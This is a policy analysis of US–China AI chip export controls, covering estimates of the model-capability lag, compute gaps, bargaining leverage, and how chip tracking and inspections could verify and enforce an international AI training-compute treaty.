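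*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 also trailed the best American models in a simulated attack, completing 17 of the 32 steps on average against their 28.5. It took full control of a target in none of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. These results are preliminary and cover only cyber skills, but together with Epoch's October estimate, they make it unlikely that the whole US lead disappeared in July. Four to eight months is a fair summary of the lag, though it could be shorter in some kinds of programming.

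### Why open-weight models are an imperfect proxy

Several of these figures describe open-weight models rather than Chinese models specifically. Epoch's two comparisons give similar results because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But if a Chinese company kept its best model private, the open-weight figures would overstate how far behind China is.

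This doesn't seem to have mattered much in early 2026. Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba offered only through its own service, scored 149.1 on Epoch's index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released three weeks later, scored 151.6. However, the difference could grow. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. A lag measured from the day the public can download a model includes any such delay.

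Other errors make the American lead look too small. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and American companies sometimes keep their most capable systems private. Developers of open-weight models may also tune them more aggressively to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. According to the same analysis, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that may degrade them, which would make the lead look too large. CAISI avoided this problem by running the models on its own servers. If Epoch's estimate of four months were too low by a factor of two, the true lead would be eight months, the same as CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4.

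The dispute over measurement also affects bargaining. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more believable to an outsider because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included private ones, which are harder to prepare for. But Chinese officials can't check the private tests and may not trust an American agency to run them. So the earlier example, in which Washington and Beijing couldn't reach a deal because they disagreed about who was winning, is quite realistic.

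### The compute behind the models

The US lead in compute looks much larger than its lead in models. Astral Codex Ten's rough estimate is that the US has about ten times as much compute as China, and Epoch AI's figures for individual models are consistent with that. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, released around the start of 2026, each took 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, while GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 to 16 times as many. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and training one model is only part of what a company does with its chips.

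Chinese companies have trained strong models with much less compute. According to Epoch AI, xAI trained Grok 3 with about a hundred times as many operations as DeepSeek used for the version of V3 released a month later. Grok 3 scored 138.7 and V3 scored 136.5, a difference within the margin of error. This is an extreme case, since xAI may have used its compute badly. But it shows that a large shortage of chips can produce only a small gap between models, and that selling chips to China might not narrow that gap much.

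Chatham House, a London think tank, makes a similar argument about DeepSeek in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*. It says better algorithms have made chips less of a chokepoint, although it accepts that the controls limit how much compute Chinese companies have. But American companies can use better algorithms too, which weakens the argument. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and a company that applies them to ten times as many chips should still have a better model or serve more customers.

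Chinese companies get foreign compute mainly by buying chips with a licence, smuggling them, or renting them abroad. Renting may supply the most. ChinaTalk's illustrative figure for large rented clusters was the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s. By May 2026 BIS had approved about 880,000 chips of similar speed, so even if every approved chip had arrived, licensed sales would have supplied about three quarters as much compute as renting. Many never arrived, and the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong equalled half the rented total.

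Smuggling is harder to measure because everyone involved has a reason to hide it. Chatham House describes it as reportedly widespread and apparently growing, with Malaysia and Singapore as alleged routes. The Los Angeles Times reports that American authorities have accused one Singaporean firm of helping to divert restricted Nvidia chips. Adding estimates of smuggled and rented chips together could also count some chips twice, since a data centre may rent out smuggled chips.

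If these rough figures are close to right, the remote-access rule could take away more of China's compute than the H200 decision offered it. How much China loses will depend on the licences BIS grants.

### The chips China makes and the ones it won't buy

Huawei leads China's effort to replace Nvidia. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published in spring 2025 by the Washington think tank ITIF, reported that analysts expected Huawei's newest Ascend chips to perform about as well as Nvidia's H100 and cost 60 to 70% as much. SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer that competes with Taiwan's TSMC, was reportedly close to making chips with a 5-nanometre process, while TSMC was already at 2 nanometres (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips).

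These were forecasts, and ITIF's comparisons warrant some caution. It calls the H20 comparable to the H100, although Nvidia made the H20 much slower to meet the US limits. A good chip is also of limited use if its manufacturer can't make many. ITIF concluded that China was probably still a few years behind American chipmakers.

If the forecast for Huawei was roughly right, though, the H200 offers Beijing little new. It has more memory than the H100 but the same rated performance. A Blackwell B300 is about 3.4 times as fast, so a Chinese chip that could replace an H200 would still be a poor replacement for the chips American companies are installing.

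In November 2026 Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips. He added that China was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times, but gave no measure of the gap. He also had a reason to describe tighter controls as working, because he had just won an argument for them inside the administration.

Chinese companies may have needed more chips than they ordered. Sellers had asked BIS for permission to ship more than 3.4 million, presumably because they expected customers, but Beijing slowed the purchases. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the absence of chip controls from the May summit partly to Beijing feeling less urgency about getting relief as it became more self-sufficient. That may be true of the H200, but it is less convincing for the controls in general, since Beijing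 protested when Washington tightened them in June and promised countermeasures over the remote-access rule.

Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that the controls are "the key obstacle to China's AI progress". Both his view and MLex's account can be right, because China could do without the H200 and still suffer from losing rented Blackwell chips or being unable to buy the tools to make enough chips of its own.

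Bessent's two claims are also a problem for anyone who wants to offer China chips in exchange for safety commitments. If China is many years behind and still turns down American chips, it is giving up a lot for independence. The further behind it is, the more it must be giving up, and the less likely it is that an offer of more chips would persuade Beijing to accept something it dislikes.

China's stated aims may also lower its demand for the best chips. It says it wants specialised AI throughout its industries, not an all-powerful superintelligence. A factory that inspects parts with a small model doesn't need a cluster of Nvidia Blackwell chips. But Chinese companies are plainly trying to match the best American models, so the stated aims are probably only part of what China wants.

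### How much self-reliance came before the controls

China was trying to make its own chips long before October 2022. The government set up chip investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024, according to ITIF. The historian Chris Miller has suggested that all levels of government in China together had probably invested the equivalent of the American CHIPS Act almost every year since 2014.

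The sizes of the funds allow a crude estimate of how much the controls added. The second fund was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have been about 299 billion yuan, or 87% of its actual size, so most of the money looks like a continuation of older policy. But three funds are too few to establish a trend, and the second fund, set up in 2019, may have been partly a response to earlier American pressure.

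Huawei's history shows how hard it is to choose a starting date. TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910 chip in 2019. American restrictions on Huawei pushed it to move production to mainland China before the general chip controls existed, and by 2022 it had the slightly better 910B.

The October 2022 controls probably had more effect on demand for Chinese chips than on state spending. A subsidy can help Huawei design a chip, but before the controls a company like Alibaba could buy a better one from Nvidia. Once Washington stopped those sales, Huawei had customers who would accept an inferior product and help improve it. ITIF calls this a "greater market opportunity" for Chinese suppliers. Reopening H200 sales should have returned some of that market to Nvidia, but Beijing protected Chinese suppliers by limiting purchases of the H200. Easing the controls may therefore not reverse the shift to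 Chinese chips that they encouraged.

### Whether the leverage grows or decays

The United States should bargain early if controls speed up substitution, before China stops needing its chips, but it can get more by waiting if the gap in compute grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controls do China 10 units of harm a year and that a safety commitment would do it 6. If Chinese substitutes reduce the harm from the controls by 30% a year, it falls to 7 after one year and 4.9 after two, when China would prefer the controls to the commitment. If the harm instead grows by 30% a year, it reaches 16.9 after two years, and Washington could ask for a commitment nearly three times as burdensome as the first.

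It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing or shrinking, because one measure of it can grow while another shrinks. In another hypothetical example, the United States starts with ten times China's compute. Each year, the United States doubles its compute and China triples its own.

| Year | US compute | China's compute | US compute for each unit of China's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
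| 2 | 40 | 9 | 4.4 | 31 |
| 4 | 160 | 81 | 2.0 | 79 |
| 5 | 320 | 243 | 1.3 | 77 |
| 6 | 640 | 729 | 0.9 | China ahead by 89 |

For four years, a supporter of the controls who said the gap was growing and a critic who said China was catching up would both be right. The ratio between the two countries' compute probably matters more for the quality of models, which tends to improve each time a developer multiplies its compute. The difference matters more for how many AI agents each country can run. It could also matter more for research if AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. In that case, an early advantage might grow so quickly that China never reached its year-six position.

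The measured lag hasn't grown that way yet. UK AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber skills fell between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models rose from three months to four. Neither change is large. But the frontier is moving faster than before, so the same lag in months now means a larger gap in capability. Seven months of progress equals 3.5 points at the 6 points a year Epoch gives for models without step-by-step reasoning, and about 8 points at the current 14 points a year.

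Different kinds of access also lose their value at different speeds. An offer of H200s loses value with every new generation of Nvidia chips, even if Huawei makes no progress. China can also stockpile chips. The Los Angeles Times reports that months of argument in Washington before the remote-access rule gave China time to get American chips "through the back door". China can't stockpile rented compute, so the leverage from it should last longer, at least until Chinese data centres can do the same work.

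Chipmaking tools probably give the most lasting leverage, because China would escape the other restrictions by making chips at home. ITIF thinks the chip bans have backfired but still wants to keep the controls on the most advanced tools, because it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Those controls depend on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make many of the tools, so Washington couldn't make or withdraw an offer on them entirely by itself.

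### What this dependence could buy

Offering access to the H200 would gain Washington very little in negotiations with China, but offering access to rented compute looks more promising. Chinese companies use a lot of it, Beijing objected when Washington restricted it, and BIS must decide on licences anyway. Washington could grant the licences for a year at a time and renew them only if China kept its commitments under an agreement.

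In return, Washington could plausibly ask for commitments that Beijing partly wants already and could make without giving up much. China might require its companies to report serious AI incidents, or to test their most capable models for cyber and biological dangers before release. It might also agree to have companies briefly delay publishing the weights of models that do badly on these tests. China would probably refuse a permanent ban on open-weight releases, but Z.ai has shown that at least one Chinese company will accept a delay. Even these commitments might be hard to get, since Chinese security officials may dislike depending on rented American chips as much as buying them.

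Access to Blackwell chips would be a stronger offer, and access to the most advanced chipmaking tools would be stronger still. In return, China might agree to regular outside testing or promise not to train certain kinds of system. But both the chips and the tools would help China build the models that worry the US government.

Probably none of these offers could secure a cap on compute. A cap at present levels would fix the ratio of American to Chinese compute at about ten to one, and bringing China up to even half the American total would require five times its current compute. Washington is unlikely to sell that many chips to a rival, and Beijing is unlikely to trust it to keep supplying them. Beijing would more easily accept an equal limit that left China room to grow, but then the main American concession would be limiting its own compute, and chip sales would be a small addition.

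## Chip controls as a means of verifying and enforcing an agreement

Even if the United States can't trade chips for a cap on compute, its control over the chip supply might help enforce one. A government that decides who gets chips may know where they are, and it can stop supplying a country that cheats. How much this helps depends on what inspectors would need to find out.

### What inspectors would have to check

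The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence because it fears human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and smaller runs would need no permission.

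This is much stricter than anything the two governments are likely to discuss soon. But a looser cap would also require counting the chips, finding them and learning what they are used for.

Counting new chips is the easiest part of verifying an agreement, because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, only ASML makes the machines that print their finest features, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory they use. Inspectors at these companies' plants could record each AI chip and track it through packaging, sale and installation.

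Chips already in use are harder to count. Under the draft, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. The government would then give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' types, numbers and locations, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice.

A government could leave a secret data centre off its register, so the other side would have to search for one. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the substations and heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of that size. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips and expect serious difficulty below 100.

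Whether that is good enough depends on where the cap is set. The table uses their assumptions about how efficiently the chips would run and Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the compute used for GPT-5.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Could outsiders find it? | Days to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations | Days to match GPT-5's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 0.1 | 8 |
| 10,000 | Probably | 1.2 | 77 |
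| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 | 772 |
| 100 | Hard below this size | 117 | 7,716 |

A cap at about GPT-5's scale looks fairly easy to check, because a cluster small enough to escape notice would need more than two years to exceed it. The same cluster could exceed the MIRI limit in 12 days.

Better algorithms would weaken either cap. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued for two years, 1,000 H100s could train a model as capable as GPT-5 in about 86 days instead of 772. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, which controlling the chip supply would not help enforce. They would check compliance through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers.

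Checking what the chips are used for is the hardest part. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much the same from outside as one answering questions with a permitted model. Inspectors could measure the traffic between chips, which is far heavier during training with 2025 methods. They could also require slow cables between chips, which would let a company serve customers but make large-scale training impractical. Alternatively, the operator could declare every job it runs, so that inspectors can rerun a sample and check whether the results match. If none of these methods gave enough assurance, the draft would require the operator to switch the chips off.

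### What the present controls already record

BIS designed its controls to restrict supply, but some of its paperwork would be useful to a treaty inspector.

| Task | What US controls already provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Licence applications give numbers and buyers, and a US laboratory tests H200s bound for China | Smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips that stay in the United States |
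| Confirming location | Exporters file monthly reports on exempt American-owned recipients in five countries | A regular check on most chips after delivery |
| Checking use | Suppliers must find out how much compute Chinese customers use | What those customers do with it |

Licensing records can overstate how many chips buyers have received. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the nearly 880,000 chips approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by May 2026. To count chips, an inspector would need to check delivery records and then visit the data centre.

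The remote-access rule comes closer to what a treaty would need, because data centres have to identify their customers and add up each customer's use across linked sites. But its threshold of 12 million TPP is about 47 times the MIRI draft's. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s without triggering the rule and pass 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. BIS could lower the threshold, but it would also have to start asking what customers were training. So far, the type of use matters mainly in its exemption for recommender systems.

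### Tracking a chip after it leaves the factory

Smugglers usually buy chips legally through a shell company or distributor in a third country, relabel them and ship them to China. The company may have vanished by the time anyone checks. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes this pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and says some shipments contain 10,000 chips.

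He also explains how a chip could reveal its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The reply can't travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives three milliseconds after the server sends its signal must be within about 300 kilometres of the server. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer without copying its secret key.

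Location checks can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not which data centre it is in within a city. A treaty could combine these checks with visits by inspectors.

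Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored it in the House. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking or monitoring of advanced AI chips sent abroad, to help prevent their diversion to countries such as China. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

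Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the Act got the last approval its sponsors needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not yet when she wrote.

Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Three days before the approval, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the server reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia. The software works with the H100 and H200, but its cryptographic proof of identity covers only Blackwell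 and later chips.

Nvidia says it will also inspect chips in person after delivery. It hasn't announced any penalty for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to rely on data that an American company collects for American audits.

### How much of China's compute outsiders could count

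Multiplying two shares gives a rough estimate of how far supply controls could verify a limit on China without Chinese help. The first is the share of China's compute that comes from foreign-made chips, which foreigners can count when they leave the factory or the seller. The second is the share of those chips that somebody is still tracking.

ChinaTalk gives an illustrative figure of 1.2 million rented H100s. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Adding a reasonable middle figure of 500,000 smuggled chips to the rented ones gives a total of 1.7 million foreign-made chips. If the remote-access rule led to perfect tracking of rented chips, 71% of that total would be tracked.

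Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If each were as fast as an H100, foreign-made chips would be 89% of the total and coverage would be 63%. More Chinese chips would quickly reduce that figure:

| Chinese-made chips (in H100s) | Foreign-made share | Tracked share of foreign-made chips | Share of China's compute covered |
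|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 89% | 71% | 63% |
| 1 million | 63% | 71% | 44% |
| 3 million | 36% | 71% | 26% |

These numbers are very rough. They leave out the weaker Nvidia chips that China bought legally, and they are based on the assumption that no chip is counted twice, although some data centres may rent out smuggled chips. With Kessler's figure for Huawei, coverage would be 80% at the low estimate of smuggling and 50% at the high one.

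Perfect tracking of rented chips is also a long way off. Nvidia says its software covers more than 100,000 chips worldwide. Even if that meant 100,000 H100s, all serving Chinese customers, which is very unlikely, coverage would be about 5%.

The calculation also shows that denying China compute conflicts with keeping track of it. If BIS refused licences for two thirds of the rented compute, leaving 400,000 rented H100s, China would have less compute, but coverage would fall from 63% to 36% because the lost chips are the ones outsiders could count. If Chinese companies replaced the lost 800,000 with domestic chips, coverage would fall to 21%, and the number of uncounted chips would rise from 700,000 to 1.5 million. Scher and colleagues stress the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, because a secret project needs only enough chips for one dangerous training run.

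China could fix most of this by agreeing to let inspectors into its chip factories and data centres. Coverage would then depend much more on Chinese consent than on American licences.

### Cutting off a country that cheats

A treaty also needs a way to respond when inspectors find cheating. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) clearly explains how the chip supply could provide one. Like Aschenbrenner, he draws on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech and the nuclear regime that followed it, but he pays more attention to the rules that members would have to keep.

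Under O'Keefe's plan, members would regulate the most advanced AI in their own countries to a common safety standard. Countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. Members would jointly keep AI chips and large amounts of cloud computing from countries outside the agreement. Experts from a central organisation, fellow members and the intelligence agencies of powerful members would all check compliance. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of its chip and computing supply. When he wrote, the United States and its allies accounted for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so the threat of being cut off would have been serious for most countries.

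Members would get access to chips, which would give them a reason to follow the rules. BIS's current controls give China no such reason, because no promise about AI safety would get it a Blackwell chip. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. He notes that China is trying to build its own chip industry, which would make expulsion less of a deterrent.

Scher and colleagues would also use access to chips as a reward for joining. Once China joined, its purchases of AI chips would have a presumption of approval, and the strict controls would apply to countries that stayed out. Chipmaking tools would still need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, because a country could keep using them for years after leaving the treaty.

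The US can threaten to cut off China's chip supply only if it is still supplying chips. Nvidia's revenue from sales to Chinese data centres was already near zero in August 2026, according to The Standard, and the company has since stopped selling the H200 to China. Washington can still threaten to cut off access to rented compute and chipmaking tools, but it already withholds Blackwell chips, so it can't use that as a threat. McGuire and Amodei want to keep the controls in place whatever China agrees to, so their approach would give up much of the enforcement power that the controls could provide.

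Congress may make the threat even harder to use. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. Lau and colleagues describe a November version that would have permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips. A president bound by such a law couldn't promise China those chips as a reward for keeping a treaty.

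A well-supplied country would feel a cut-off in chip exports slowly, because the chips it already had would last a few years. If China's chips were evenly spread in age and each lasted four years, losing new supplies would reduce its stock by about an eighth in six months. A secret training run could be finished by then. Washington could cut off rented compute almost at once, which would make it a much better enforcement tool.

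### What happened when China suspected a backdoor

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington said it would allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks from "backdoors" in the chip (hidden ways for outsiders to reach or control it) and to provide supporting documents. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

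Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 could secretly report its location or be shut down remotely. A bill to require tracking had been before Congress since May, but it wasn't law and had not changed the H20. Over the following weeks, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

The accusation may have been partly an excuse, since Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips and a security scare would help. But Beijing could point to a real bill to show that the American interest in tracking existed. This is some of the better evidence for the critics' general argument, because an American proposal to enforce the chip controls gave Beijing a public reason to distrust technology that a treaty might need.

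The harm is probably limited to devices that Washington imposes on its own. A tracker on a chip in Malaysia mainly affects smugglers and companies that break their licences, and China has no obvious right to object to it. A remote off switch in a Chinese data centre is much more threatening. If Beijing thought the United States could turn off Chinese banks' computers in a crisis over Taiwan, it would be foolish to install such chips, however much it wanted an AI treaty. A few days after the summons, Nvidia's security chief warned that hackers could use kill switches too.

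### Devices that both sides could inspect

American and Chinese engineers could try to avoid this problem by designing the monitoring equipment together. Each side could choose devices at random from a batch, take some apart and install the rest. The simplest devices would sit outside the chips and measure electricity, heat or network traffic. Neither side would then have to trust a processor designed by the other, which would have tens of billions of transistors.

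Arms control offers a useful precedent. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched the gates of a former missile factory and could weigh departing vehicles, and in some cases X-ray them, without entering the factory. START I, a later American-Soviet treaty, required each side to share the signals from its missile tests and the equipment needed to read them. Scher and colleagues suggest similar outside monitoring for sensitive data centres, but think inspectors would need more than that to rule out forbidden training.

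The proposal would also place any remote off switch under the treaty's governing council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Both members would have to agree to every active decision. This answers Beijing's fear that Washington could turn off Chinese chips on its own, but it also lets China veto a shutdown meant to punish its own cheating. Engineers could instead design chips that stop unless both governments regularly renew their permission, but then either government could shut down the other's data centres by doing nothing. It is therefore difficult to see how a shared switch could be both easy to accept and useful against a cheat.

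The technology isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues rely on an earlier estimate that chip monitoring able to resist a capable government cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might be available in months. Companies would then need more time to make new chips or adapt old ones. O'Keefe is also unsure how well such devices would withstand a well-funded attacker. Until the devices work, the draft would require inspectors to stay in the data centres or the chips to be switched off.

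### Enforcing a limit on the United States

BIS's export controls cover chips that leave the United States and barely affect American companies that train models there. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Chip Security Act, said before Huang's Senate hearing in December that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Eastland. A mutual cap would also have to cover chips that stay in the United States.

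China could count many of those chips without American help. Newspapers report on the largest data centres, satellites can photograph them, and Nvidia publishes its sales. But Chinese officials couldn't learn from this whether OpenAI or Anthropic was training a forbidden model. They would need people or trusted equipment inside American data centres to find that out, and American companies would have to declare their training runs.

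Congress could require companies to cooperate. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1998 law and Commerce Department regulations applied its rules to American firms. The Commerce Department, which now restricts chip exports to China, could also inspect American data centres, but it would need a new law. The US Constitution might also require the government to compensate companies if it took their chips to move them to monitored sites.

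O'Keefe's threat of expulsion would also be weak against the United States, since a group that depends on American chip designers can hardly deny chips to America. He wants procedures that restrain the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", but he doesn't say what would happen if a powerful member ignored them. Scher and colleagues propose a more even-handed treaty, in which either country's inspectors could refuse the other's training runs. They acknowledge that it would give up the American lead in AI, which defenders of the chip controls most want to protect.

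If the United States broke a cap, China's most practical response might be an export control of its own. Its rare-earth restrictions of October 2025 soon won a concession from Washington. China could make a similar threat to defend an AI agreement, as long as American companies still needed its minerals.
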